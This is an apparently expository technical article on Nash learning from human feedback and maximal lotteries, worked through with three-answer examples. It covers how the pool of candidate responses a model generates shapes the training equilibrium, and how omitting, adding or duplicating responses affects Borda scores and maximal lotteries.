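# How the model that proposes responses sets the agenda in Nash-equilibrium preference learning

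## Preference learning as a game between responses

Preference learning is the part of a language model's training that uses people's choices between responses. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. After many thousands of choices, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model so that it writes more of what annotators picked. Most developers do this by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first turns the choices into a numerical score for each response. A newer family of methods skips the score and treats the choices as payoffs in a two-player game. Each player puts forward a response, and the player whose response people prefer wins. Training aims at the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing how it picks responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gave the approach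 its name.

A language model, usually the one in training, writes the responses that are compared in the game. Its position resembles that of a committee chair who decides which motions come to a vote. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn many preferences into one decision, call such a chair the agenda setter.

### From choices to scores

A language model assigns a probability to every response it could give to a prompt. Researchers in this field call a model, seen as that probability distribution, a *policy*. Hold one prompt fixed, and write P(x ≻ y) for the share of people who prefer response x to response y, with anyone indifferent counting half for each side. The *margin* of x over y is

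M(x, y) = P(x ≻ y) − P(y ≻ x).

If 60% of people prefer response x to response y and the other 40% prefer y, x's margin over y is 0.2 and y's margin over x is −0.2. A response with a positive margin over every other response is a *Condorcet winner*.

Standard RLHF rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a reward r and that

P(x ≻ y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)).

Developers fit a reward model that makes people's observed choices as probable as possible, then train the policy to write responses with high rewards. If everyone shared one scale of quality and applied it with some noise, the fitted model would recover that scale. But people disagree about what a good answer is, so the model has to reduce their conflicting preferences to a single scale.

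It does so by a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The *Borda score* of a response is its average win rate against the responses in some pool. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry rewards put responses in the order of their Borda scores when annotators compare pairs drawn uniformly from the alternatives. The survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, gives the result for any distribution D that supplies the comparisons:

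Borda(x) = the average of P(x ≻ z), with z drawn from D.

The proof uses the fact that the derivative of the loss with respect to r(x) is zero at the best fit. This implies that Borda(x) equals the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict for x against D. That predicted win rate rises with r(x), so a higher reward always goes with a higher Borda score. The argument assumes unlimited data and a freely adjustable reward for each response, and real reward models have neither.

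Munos and colleagues proved that unless the Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences exactly, changing the distribution that responses are sampled from can change the fitted rewards, even if the preferences stay the same.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue beats each rival by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, but red wins seven of its ten individual comparisons and blue wins six. When they trained a small model on 2,048 simulated comparisons from this population, RLHF taught it to answer "red" almost every time. When they removed green from the options, the same procedure taught it to answer "blue", even though all five people rank green below red.

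### Majority cycles

A Condorcet winner need not exist. Suppose one person ranks x over y over z, another y over z over x, and another z over x over y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the majority preference is cyclic even though each person's ranking is consistent.

No reward function can reproduce the circle, because it would need r(x) > r(y), r(y) > r(z) and r(z) > r(x) all at once. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) point out that a reward model therefore has to break the tie somewhere, and noise in the data determines where. Maura-Rivero and colleagues saw this happen when they used RLHF to train a model on a population whose rankings treated three colours alike. The model ended up giving a single colour every time.

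Cycles also occur in practice. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, cite evidence from learning systems built on pairwise comparison that there is regularly no Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that such a winner is unlikely when every possible text is a candidate.

### The maximal lottery

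One way out is to choose at random, with the right odds. A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution p over the alternatives such that, for every alternative y,

Σₓ p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0.

For any fixed response y, on average at least as many people prefer a response drawn from p as prefer y. Because this is true for every y, it is also true for any mixture of responses, so no other lottery beats p.

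Maximal lotteries are also the equilibrium strategies of a two-player game. Each player names an alternative, and the first player receives the margin of their alternative over the other's. The game is zero-sum and symmetric, so neither player can guarantee an average payoff above zero. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 ensures that each player has a randomised strategy with an expected payoff of at least zero, whatever the opponent does. These strategies are the maximal lotteries, so at least one always exists, and linear programming can find it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it receives all the probability. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, add that the maximal lottery is unique in almost all cases, including whenever the number of voters is odd.

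Kreweras described the idea in 1965, using only the sign of each margin, so that a majority of one vote counted as much as a landslide. Fishburn came to it independently in 1984, studied it in more detail and let the size of the margins count. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have all rediscovered it since. Dudík and colleagues introduced it to machine learning as the *von Neumann winner*, a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy. They wanted systems such as search engines to learn from users' choices between two rankings of results, and could not assume that one ranking beat all the others.

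### Nash learning

Munos and colleagues brought the idea to language models. For two policies π and π′, let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. *Nash learning* seeks the policy

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

which is the policy with the best result against its worst opponent.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as a two-stage protocol. Developers first fit a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates P(x ≻ y). The model can represent cyclic preferences because it does not have to place responses on a single scale. Developers then optimise the policy toward the equilibrium of the game that the preference model defines. In the version by Munos and colleagues, the current policy generates one response at each step and an alternative policy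 generates another. The alternative is either a blend of the current policy with the starting model or a running average of past versions. The reward for the first response is the preference model's estimate of the probability that it is preferred to the second. Swamy and colleagues need only one policy, which plays against itself by generating several responses and rewarding each with its win rate against the rest.

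Maura-Rivero and colleagues formally linked Nash learning to voting theory. Since P(x ≻ y) = (1 + M(x, y))/2, the policy with the best worst-case win rate also has the best worst-case margin. They prove that when the alternatives are all possible texts up to some maximum length, the solution to the Nash learning problem is the maximal lottery over them. This holds even if some people are indifferent between texts, provided they pick at random. The theorem covers the game without KL regularisation, the penalty developers usually add for straying from the starting model. In their experiments, a policy trained with the algorithm of Swamy and colleagues answered "blue" almost always for the five-person population, and gave each colour about a third of the time when preferences formed a cycle.

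### An example with three answers

In this example, a prompt has three substantively different answers, a, b and c. Each entry below is the margin of the row answer over the column answer.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| **b** | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **c** | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

Most people prefer a to b (60%), b to c (70%), and c to a (80%), so there is no Condorcet winner.

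To find the maximal lottery, suppose that all three answers have positive probability. The lottery must then tie with each of them exactly. If it beat one of them and lost to none, it would on average beat itself, which is impossible. A tie with a requires −0.2p(b) + 0.6p(c) = 0, so p(b) = 3p(c). A tie with b requires 0.2p(a) − 0.4p(c) = 0, so p(a) = 2p(c). The probabilities add up to one, which gives

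p(a) = 1/3, p(b) = 1/2, p(c) = 1/6.

The check is quick:

- Against a: −0.2 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/6 = −0.1 + 0.1 = 0.
- Against b: 0.2 × 1/3 − 0.4 × 1/6 = 0.
- Against c: −0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = −0.2 + 0.2 = 0.

No other lottery satisfies these equations, so this one is unique. (Kreweras's version, which ignores the size of the margins, would give each answer a third.)

Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two answers. Answer b gets the highest probability because c beats a by the largest margin. The probability of b depends as much on how a and c compare with each other as on how many people like b.

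The Borda scores, by contrast, depend on the mix of responses in the comparison pool. When each answer is compared equally often with the other two, b and c tie with a win rate of 0.55, and a's is 0.4. If half the responses in the pool are a and the rest are split evenly between b and c, c comes first. If half are c, b comes first, and if four fifths are b, a comes first. A reward model fitted to the same people's choices could therefore rank any of the three first.

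The three majority shares add up to 2.1, but a person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities. At least a tenth of the people represented in the table must therefore have circular preferences themselves. This is consistent with the theory, since Munos and colleagues assume only that P(x ≻ y) and P(y ≻ x) add up to one, and Brandl and colleagues note that maximal lotteries do not require individuals to have transitive preferences. If such people seem implausible, halving every margin removes the need for them without changing the lottery.

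### The responses that training compares

Getting the alternatives into the game is harder than computing an equilibrium like this one. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that a simple update rule converges to the original, unpenalised equilibrium whenever there is one that gives every alternative some probability, as there is here.

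The theorem that links Nash learning to maximal lotteries covers every text up to a length limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 texts of a hundred tokens, but training compares only those that some policy has generated. Munos and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that a preference model, unlike a reward model, does not depend on which policy wrote the training pairs. In the ideal case, this is true of the margins, since 70% of people prefer b to c regardless of which policy wrote them. But their result covers only responses that the generating policies have some chance of producing, and it does not settle which margins become part of the game. Even in the experiments with three colours, Maura-Rivero and colleagues made a tenth of each training batch a uniform sample of the three words to aid training.

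*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) bounds how much is lost when the game is limited to responses sampled from a base policy. The method draws N responses, queries a preference model on every pair, and solves the resulting game exactly. The solution falls short of the equilibrium over all responses by at most 3εC, provided that N is at least 4 log(2/ε) × C. Here ε is the preference model's error, and C measures how poorly the base policy covers the space of responses. For a finite set of responses, C is one divided by the probability of the rarest. If the base policy produces a response once in a thousand attempts, C is at least 1,000, and the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 1/3,000. The paper also constructs cases in which no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor.

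Drawing fresh responses during training does not automatically help. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that each update to the policy also determines which responses are compared next. They construct a game in which a standard iterative method very probably stays a fixed distance from equilibrium unless the number of samples grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, because the responses that would expose the policy's weakness rarely appear. In the example with answers a, b and c, Nash learning can therefore be relied on to reach the probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 only if some policy generates all three answers often enough to be compared.

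## What control over the candidate pool amounts to

Whoever chooses the options that people compare has power over the result, even if people's own choices settle every comparison. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, described an agenda setter as a group with a monopoly over the proposals that voters see. One of their examples is a school district that holds a referendum on its budget. Voters can approve the proposed budget or reject it and fall back on an amount set by law, but they cannot propose their own.

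Suppose each voter prefers whichever budget is closer to their ideal, and the median voter's ideal is $10 million. If the fallback is $6 million, officials who want the largest possible budget can win approval for $14 million. If the fallback is zero, they can get $20 million. Romer and Rosenthal attribute this power to "barriers to entry" in the formulation of alternatives, meaning that nobody else can put $10 million on the ballot.

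An agenda setter may also control the order of votes. Plott and Levine (1978) studied this in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* as members of a flying club that was about to choose its aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. The members had narrowed the options to a few hundred but still disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine concluded that controlling the agenda alone seems enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, though they did not know how wide a range of circumstances this covers.

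Majority cycles give a chair this kind of control. In the example with three answers, most people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. A chair who wants a can hold a vote between b and c, then put the winner, b, against a. Starting with a against c leads to b, and starting with a against b leads to c. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved that when options vary along several dimensions, cycles generally extend over the whole space. A chair can then design a series of two-way votes that ends at virtually any option, including one that everybody likes less than some alternative.

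*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes one proposal after another to sophisticated voters, who think ahead. If preferences meet a condition called manipulability, the setter still gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium.

Nash learning removes control over the order of votes, because the equilibrium depends on all the margins in the pool at once, but it leaves control over what is in the pool. An annotator who dislikes both responses cannot reject them in favour of a status quo, so if every response in the pool is poor, the equilibrium is a mixture of poor responses.

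Rosenthal (1990) points out in *The Setter Model* that predicting the outcome of agenda control requires knowing what the setter wants, among other things. The results below describe what a proposer can bring about, and they hold whether or not a language model has anything like motives.

### Leaving an answer out

The theorem that links Nash learning to maximal lotteries concerns the set of all possible responses. A proposer can realistically produce far fewer. The candidate pool is smaller still, since it contains only the responses the proposer has generated.

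A language model gives every text some probability, but a response with a probability of one in a million has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples.

In theory, a response this rare can recover. Without the KL penalty, each step of the algorithm by Munos and colleagues multiplies a response's probability by e^(ηw) and then rescales, where w is the response's win rate against the current policy and η is the learning rate. Suppose a policy answers c once in a million times and a the rest of the time. Since c beats a 80% of the time, its win rate is 0.3 higher than a's. With η = 0.1, c becomes as probable as a after about 460 steps. But this calculation updates every response at every step. Training on samples provides no direct evidence for c until c appears, which takes a million samples on average.

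A proposer can change the pool by omitting a response, adding a new one, or adding copies or rewordings of one already there (clones), which raise separate questions. The effect of omission is easiest to work out in the example, because when only two answers remain, the one most people prefer gets all the probability.

| Omitted answer | Remaining answers | Answer chosen | Share who prefer the omitted answer to the chosen one |
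|---|---|---|---|
| c | a, b | a | 80% |
| a | b, c | b | 60% |
| b | a, c | c | 70% |

A proposer that can leave out any one answer can therefore make any of the three certain to win, by omitting the answer that would have beaten it. Omitting c gives the least popular result, even though c has the lowest probability in the full lottery, at 1/6. An answer's probability under the equilibrium policy is therefore a poor guide to how much omitting it matters.

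### When a change to the pool matters

Some omissions have no effect. Let p be a maximal lottery over a pool, and remove only responses to which p gives zero probability. For every response y that remains, the condition

Σₓ p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0

still holds, because neither p nor the margins have changed. So p is maximal over the smaller pool too.

If p was the only maximal lottery before the removal, it is also the only one afterwards. A standard result on zero-sum games implies that a unique maximal lottery strictly beats every response to which it gives zero probability. Suppose the smaller pool had a second maximal lottery, q. A lottery that mixes a little of q into p would still beat all the removed responses and lose to none of the others. The original pool would then have had more than one maximal lottery, contradicting the assumption that p was the only one.

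Adding a response z leaves all the old conditions in place and creates one new one:

Σₓ p(x) M(x, z) ≥ 0.

So p remains maximal after z is added exactly when z does not beat it on average. If z does beat p, and p was the only maximal lottery over the old pool, every maximal lottery over the larger pool gives z some probability. A lottery that gave z no probability would also have to be maximal over the old pool, so it would be p, which is not maximal over the larger pool because it loses to z.

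These results are closely related to a property called agenda consistency. Under this property, a lottery over responses that two pools share is maximal over the combined pool exactly when it is maximal over each pool separately. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023), which uses voting rules to rank AI systems, lists agenda consistency among the strengths of maximal lotteries. The name is a little misleading, since changing the pool can still completely change the result, as it does in the table above.

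Whether a new response gets in depends on which responses it beats, and by how much. Take the full lottery, with probabilities of 1/3 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/6 for c. Suppose 80% of people prefer z to a, 80% prefer z to c, and 80% prefer b to z. The average margin of z over the lottery is

0.6 × 1/3 − 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0,

so the lottery is still maximal, even though z beats two of the three answers by a wide margin.

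Suppose instead that z beats b with 70% support but loses to both a and c, with 35% support against each. Its average margin is −0.1 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.05, so it enters the lottery. The new maximal lottery gives b 3/11, c 4/11 and z 4/11. The probability of a drops from a third to zero, although 65% of people prefer it to z. The probability of c more than doubles because z beats b, the only answer that beats c. Since c beats a, this increase pushes a out of the lottery. A proposer can therefore make one existing answer more likely and eliminate another by adding a single response.

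### Testing a policy against outside responses

Evaluators can use the condition for addition to test a trained policy. They collect responses that the proposer did not generate, such as those from human writers or unrelated models, and ask people to compare each one with responses drawn from the policy. If an outside response wins more than half the time, the policy is not the equilibrium over any set that includes that response.

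For instance, a policy trained without c always answers a, and c beats a in 80% of comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average strays far from its expected value, shows that 26 comparisons are enough to detect this. If c were no better than a, it would win 80% or more of them less than 1% of the time. For an observed win rate of 55%, the same confidence takes about 920 comparisons, or about 2,300 per response if evaluators are testing a thousand outside responses and want to allow for the chance that some will win by luck.

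One response from outside the pool that beats the policy is enough to show that the policy is not a Nash equilibrium over all possible responses, but a failed search rules out only the responses that evaluators tried. Evaluators should also test some responses from inside the pool. If those beat the policy too, training may have stopped too early, or the KL penalty may have kept the policy away from the equilibrium. If only outside responses win, the more likely explanation is that the pool left them out.

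Munos and colleagues ran a similar test on a summarisation task, comparing 14 policies with one another and using the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. One of the policies trained with their algorithm was unbeaten, and the policy that came closest to beating it won 47% of the time. But all the other policies started from the same supervised model, and training penalised them for moving away from it. If that model almost never writes a certain kind of summary, the other 13 policies may not write it either. The comparison also averages over all of a policy's responses, so it can miss an individual response that would win.

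### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Researchers have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether extra options affect maximal lotteries. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, prove that maximal lotteries violate *regularity*, the condition that adding an alternative never raises the probability of an existing one. In their example, two of three voters prefer the first alternative to the second, so the second has a probability of 0. Adding a third alternative that beats the first and loses to the second creates a majority cycle, and each alternative then has a probability of 1/3. The increase is larger in the example with fixed margins, where adding c to a pool of a and b raises b's probability from 0 to 1/2.

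Ghasemi and colleagues study elections in which candidates arrive one at a time and a rejected candidate cannot return. A regular rule works in this setting because a new arrival never raises an existing candidate's chances, so the rule never needs to bring back someone it has rejected. For instance, picking a random voter's favourite is regular because a newcomer can only take first places away from others.

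No rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner can be regular. In the three-answer cycle, a loses to c, b loses to a, and c loses to b. When only two of these answers are in the pool, such a rule gives the loser zero probability. If the rule were regular, all three answers would also have zero probability in the full pool, which is impossible because the probabilities have to add up to one.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues, however, report that maximal lotteries are independent of irrelevant alternatives. Their evidence is the experiment with three colours, in which RLHF switched from red to blue when they removed green from the options. The policy they trained toward the maximal lottery, a copy of Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B, answered "blue" almost every time with or without green.

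The condition for addition predicts this result. Blue beats red in both versions, and green loses to blue, so green cannot affect the lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues did not test what happens when an option completes a cycle, since they did not repeat their run on cyclic preferences with a colour missing. In theory, removing any one colour would have given one of the other two a probability of 1.

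The two papers also mean different things by independence. Maura-Rivero and colleagues follow the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose definition keeps the set of options fixed and requires that the choice between two of them depend only on how people rank those two. For lotteries, they use Brandl and Brandt's version, which applies to a ranking of lotteries. Maximal lotteries satisfy it because whether one lottery beats another depends only on the margins between the responses in those two lotteries. Which lottery ranks first still depends on what other options are available.

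A third definition, from the psychologist Duncan Luce, requires the ratio between two options' probabilities to be the same in every pool. Maura-Rivero and colleagues mention it to explain why other researchers could report that RLHF satisfies independence. Maximal lotteries fail this condition in the example. With c in the pool, the ratio of a's probability to b's is 2 to 3, which depends on b's margin over c (0.4) and c's margin over a (0.6) but not on the margin between a and b.

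| Condition | What varies | Do maximal lotteries satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's independence, for rankings of lotteries | People's preferences about other responses | Yes |
| No effect from removing responses with zero probability | The pool | Yes |
| Regularity | The pool | No |
| Luce's constant ratios | The pool | No |

A proposer changes the pool without changing people's preferences, so Arrow's condition doesn't protect against it. Lanctot and colleagues criticise Nash averaging, another equilibrium method for ranking AI systems, because its results can depend heavily on which systems take part. Maximal lotteries have the same weakness when preferences are cyclic.

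### The case for calling the proposer an agenda setter

The argument has four premises:

1. People's preferences determine the margin between any two responses.
2. Training finds an equilibrium only over the responses that it compares.
3. A different pool can have a different equilibrium.
4. The proposer determines what is in the pool.

If all four hold, the proposer can change the outcome without changing anyone's preferences.

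The example proves that the equilibrium can depend on the pool. But if one response beats all other possible responses, the proposer can't change the equilibrium by adding or omitting others as long as that response stays in the pool. Leaving it out can do harm even when preferences contain no cycles, because training may settle on the best of the rest, and a large majority may prefer the missing response.

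The claim that training covers only the responses it compares is strictly true for a policy that stores a separate probability for each response. But language models generalise, so an update that favours one response also raises the probability of similar ones. A trained policy may produce responses that were never in the pool. Because these were not compared during training, generalisation does little to restore the guarantee.

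Developers also have some control over the candidate pool, since they choose the starting model and the sampling settings and can add responses from elsewhere. Using the starting model as part of the opponent does little to bring back lost responses in the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, because the algorithm blends the two models geometrically, multiplying powers of their probabilities. Suppose the current policy gives c a probability of one in a million, and the starting model gives it one in a hundred. With an exponent of 0.125 on the starting model, the blend produces c roughly once in 300,000 attempts. Drawing from the starting model an eighth of the time would instead produce it once in 800.

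It is harder to say what people's preferences determine, because training normally uses a preference model's estimates of them. Munos and colleagues call such a model "essentially invariant" to the distribution of responses in its training data. This is strictly true only of people's actual preference between two given responses, such as the 80% who prefer c to a, so the proposer may still have influence.

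The learned estimate of that share is less reliable. The proof by Munos and colleagues assumes unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, and they acknowledge that with limited data, accuracy depends on how much data there is for each pair. Suppose a policy gives response a in half of cases and response c once in a thousand. Among 10,000 random pairs of its responses, about ten will compare a with c. If the true share is 80%, an estimate from ten votes has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Munos and colleagues say one reason for the KL penalty is that estimates are better near the reference policy.

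Without data on a comparison, the estimate depends on a convention or on how the model generalises. In the colour experiments, Maura-Rivero and colleagues used a lookup table instead of a learned model, and a colour missing from the data lost every comparison with a colour that was present. This rule was for edge cases, but it would decide the outcome in the example if c were missing from the preference data. In the table, a would then beat both b and c, so training would settle on a even if the policy later generated c many times.

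The invariance claim does not address which pairs arise in training. An accurate preference model removes one kind of influence the proposer has under RLHF, where generating one answer more often can reverse the order of the other answers' scores. In the preference game, how often the proposer generates each answer does not affect the equilibrium, provided that every answer is in the pool and repeated copies count as one response. But the 80% win rate of c over a can influence training only if some policy generates c.

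## What happens when a response is duplicated exactly

A proposer can also change the pool by generating the same answer many times, and under some voting rules these duplicates change the winner. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Oregon's 1934 election for governor. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes, although two Republicans (one running as an independent) had 182,442 between them. Plurality voting counts only first choices, so the two similar candidates split the vote. Maximal lotteries are immune to duplicates, but only if the duplicates meet a precise condition.

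### What counts as a clone

In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman defined candidates as clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Voters can still disagree about which clone is best.

Maximal lotteries depend only on margins, so they need only a weaker condition, that all the responses in a group have the same margin against any given response outside it. The responses in such a group are *exact clones*. Tideman's clones always qualify, because anyone who prefers one of them to an outside response also prefers the others to it.

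The reverse is not true, because exact clones can be very different answers. Suppose half of people rank a left-wing answer first, a neutral one second and a right-wing one third, and the other half have the opposite ranking. The left-wing and right-wing answers each tie with the neutral one, so they are exact clones, even though everyone ranks the neutral answer between them.

Neither definition restricts how clones compare with each other. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition, in which a clone has the same payoff as the original against every opponent. In the preference game, this means that the two must also tie. A word-for-word copy meets this condition, but a rewording that people slightly prefer to the original does not, even though it can still be an exact clone. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt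 (2026) point out that neither this condition nor Tideman's implies the other.

| Definition | Comparison with outsiders | Comparison with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Tideman's clones | No voter ranks an outsider between them | Any margin |
| Exact clones | Equal margins | Any margin |
| Equal payoffs | Equal margins | Tie |

It is not enough for two responses to win and lose against the same opponents. If one wording of b gets 40% support against a and another gets 45%, both lose, but they are not exact clones. (They could be in Kreweras's version of the lottery, which ignores the size of the margins.)

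### Why exact clones do not affect other answers

A rule has *cloning consistency* if adding exact clones of a response leaves the probability of every response outside the group unchanged. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* gives a short proof that maximal lotteries have this property. The proof merges the clones' probabilities and then splits them again. The paper defines the property only for Tideman's clones, but the proof relies only on margins, so it covers all exact clones.

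Let G be a group of exact clones. The smaller pool contains only one of them, g, while the larger pool contains all of G. The pools are otherwise identical.

**Merging.** Take a maximal lottery p over the larger pool and move all of the group's probability to g. Against any outsider, the result is the same as before, because every clone has the same margin over that outsider. Against g, the only contribution now comes from the outsiders:

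S = Σ p(x) M(x, g), with x outside G.

We can use the larger pool to show that S cannot be negative. There, p does not lose on average to any clone, so it does not lose on average to a clone drawn at random in proportion to p. In that comparison, the clones' margins against each other cancel because M(x, y) = −M(y, x). Only S remains, so S ≥ 0. If p gives the clones no probability, they contribute nothing. The merged lottery is therefore maximal over the smaller pool.

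**Splitting.** Take a maximal lottery over the smaller pool and divide g's probability among the clones in proportion to a maximal lottery over G alone. The comparisons with outsiders again stay the same. Against any clone, the outsiders contribute S, which is at least zero because the original lottery does not lose to g. The clones' contribution is also at least zero because no clone beats a maximal lottery over G. The new lottery is therefore maximal over the larger pool.

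Together, the two steps show that the outsiders can have exactly the same probabilities in either pool. Nash learning without a KL penalty solves for the maximal lottery, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that it has this protection too.

### Flooding the pool with one answer

If the pool in the three-answer example contains one copy of a, eight of b and one of c, the copies of b have identical margins against a and c, and they tie with each other. The maximal lottery still gives probability 1/3 to a and 1/6 to c. The eight copies of b can share the remaining 1/2 in any way, since no copy is better than another.

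The Borda scores do change. A response's Borda score rises with the sum of its margins against everything in the pool:

- a: 8 × 0.2 − 0.6 = 1.0
- b (each copy): −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2
- c: 0.6 − 8 × 0.4 = −2.6

With one copy of each answer, b and c were tied for first and a was last. Now a is first and c is last, although 80% of people prefer c to a. A reward model fitted to uniformly drawn comparisons from this pool would learn the same order, given unlimited data.

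The same thing happens with the other two answers.

| Copies of a, b, c | Sum for a | Sum for each b | Sum for c | Borda winner | Lottery for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | b and c tie | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |
| 8, 1, 1 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 4.4 | c | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |
| 1, 8, 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −2.6 | a | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |
| 1, 1, 8 | −4.6 | 3.0 | 0.2 | b | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |

When the pool is filled with copies of one answer, the answer that beats it is selected. The copies tie with each other, so they add nothing to the copied answer's own sum, but each one gives another win to the answer that beats it. Marris and colleagues describe the same effect in ratings, where repeated strategies distort the scores of those that counter them.

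A few copies of an answer are enough to make the answer that beats it win. Two copies of a make c win, and two copies of c make b win. It takes five copies of b for a to win, because a beats b by only 0.2 and has to make up for its heavy loss to c. With two or three copies of b, b is the sole winner, since the copies hurt c before they help a enough. If the copied answer is a Condorcet winner, no other answer gains from the copies, and with enough of them the Condorcet winner comes first.

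Nash learning avoids this at equilibrium, but individual training steps can still favour the wrong answer. If a batch in the self-play algorithm of Swamy and colleagues contains one a, eight b's and one c, the win rates that serve as rewards are about 0.56 for a, 0.51 for each b and 0.36 for c. The update therefore favours a, as Borda would. As the policy generates a more often, c starts to win more, and then b. The algorithm returns a mixture of the policies from all steps, which in theory approaches the lottery. A single policy from the middle of training could still favour whichever answer was doing well against the most common one at the time.

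### How clones share their probability

Cloning consistency fixes a group's total probability but not how the clones divide it. *Composition consistency*, which Laffond, Lainé and Laslier introduced in 1996, fixes both. The group's total must equal the probability the rule gives to one member when the others are removed from the pool. The members must then divide that total in the proportions the rule gives when applied to the group alone. For instance, if a group's total is 1/2, and the rule would give b₁ two thirds and b₂ one third in a choice between just those two, b₁ must get 1/3 and b₂ must get 1/6.

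This implies cloning consistency, because the second step affects only the responses in the group. The reverse does not hold. Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and chooses their favourite, has cloning consistency for Tideman's clones but lacks composition consistency. Suppose one of six people ranks a over b₁ over b₂, two rank a over b₂ over b₁, and three rank b₁ over b₂ over a. Random dictatorship gives a and b₁ a probability of 1/2 each. If a were not an option, b₂ would be the favourite of two people in six, so composition consistency requires b₂ to get a third of the 1/2 that goes to the group of b₁ and b₂. It gets nothing, because the two people who prefer it to b₁ rank a first. Random dictatorship also does not protect against all exact clones. In the political example, adding the right-wing answer to a pool of the left-wing and neutral answers cuts the neutral answer's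 probability from 1/2 to zero.

Berker and colleagues give a similar example for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Removing one of two clones does not stop the other from winning, so the rule protects the group as a whole. But it elects the clone that nine of the twelve voters rank below the other.

Maximal lotteries satisfy composition consistency. The splitting step showed that clones can divide their probability according to a maximal lottery over the group. No other division is possible when the group has positive probability. The merged lottery must then tie with g, because a maximal lottery ties with every response it uses, so S = 0. Outsiders therefore contribute nothing against any of the clones, and a clone that beat the division within the group would also beat the whole lottery, which a maximal lottery doesn't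 allow.

As a result, a clone that beats all its siblings gets the group's whole share, however small its margins over them. Suppose b has two wordings with the same margins against a and c, and 51% of people prefer the first. The first wording then gets b's whole share of 1/2. If support for it fell to 49%, the second wording would get the 1/2 instead. At exactly 50%, any split of the 1/2 between them would be an equilibrium.

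A trained policy could therefore keep all three answers in the right proportions while using only one wording for each. Small errors in the data could decide which wording it uses. If 51% of people prefer the first wording, a sample of 100 votes will still show a majority for the second about 38% of the time. The policy keeps more than one wording of an answer only if the wordings tie or form a cycle. For example, if three wordings of b had the same margins among themselves as a, b and c do, they would get probabilities of 1/6, 1/4 and 1/12.

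### What is special about maximal lotteries

Many rules have cloning consistency, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer maximal lotteries. But Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (*Econometrica*, 2016) that maximal lotteries are the only rule with both composition consistency and *population consistency*, given some technical conditions such as continuity. Population consistency requires that if two separate groups of people would each choose a certain lottery, the two groups together can choose it as well.

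Brandl, Brandt and Seedig motivate both properties as limits on a central planner. Composition consistency prevents the planner from gaining by introducing variants of an alternative, and population consistency does the same for dividing the voters into groups.

Population consistency holds because the conditions for a maximal lottery are linear in the margins. If a lottery loses to nothing in either population, it loses to nothing when their margins are averaged. Other rules fail one property or the other:

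- Borda's rule has population consistency, but the flooding example shows that it is not immune to clones.
- Random dictatorship has population consistency, and it is immune to Tideman's clones, but it lacks composition consistency.
- Cubing every margin before computing the lottery preserves composition consistency, because equal margins stay equal, but population consistency fails.

With cubed margins, the answers in the example get 2/9, 3/4 and 1/36. These probabilities are just as immune to exact copies as the original 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. This immunity therefore does not by itself justify the original probabilities, and the argument for them also relies on population consistency.

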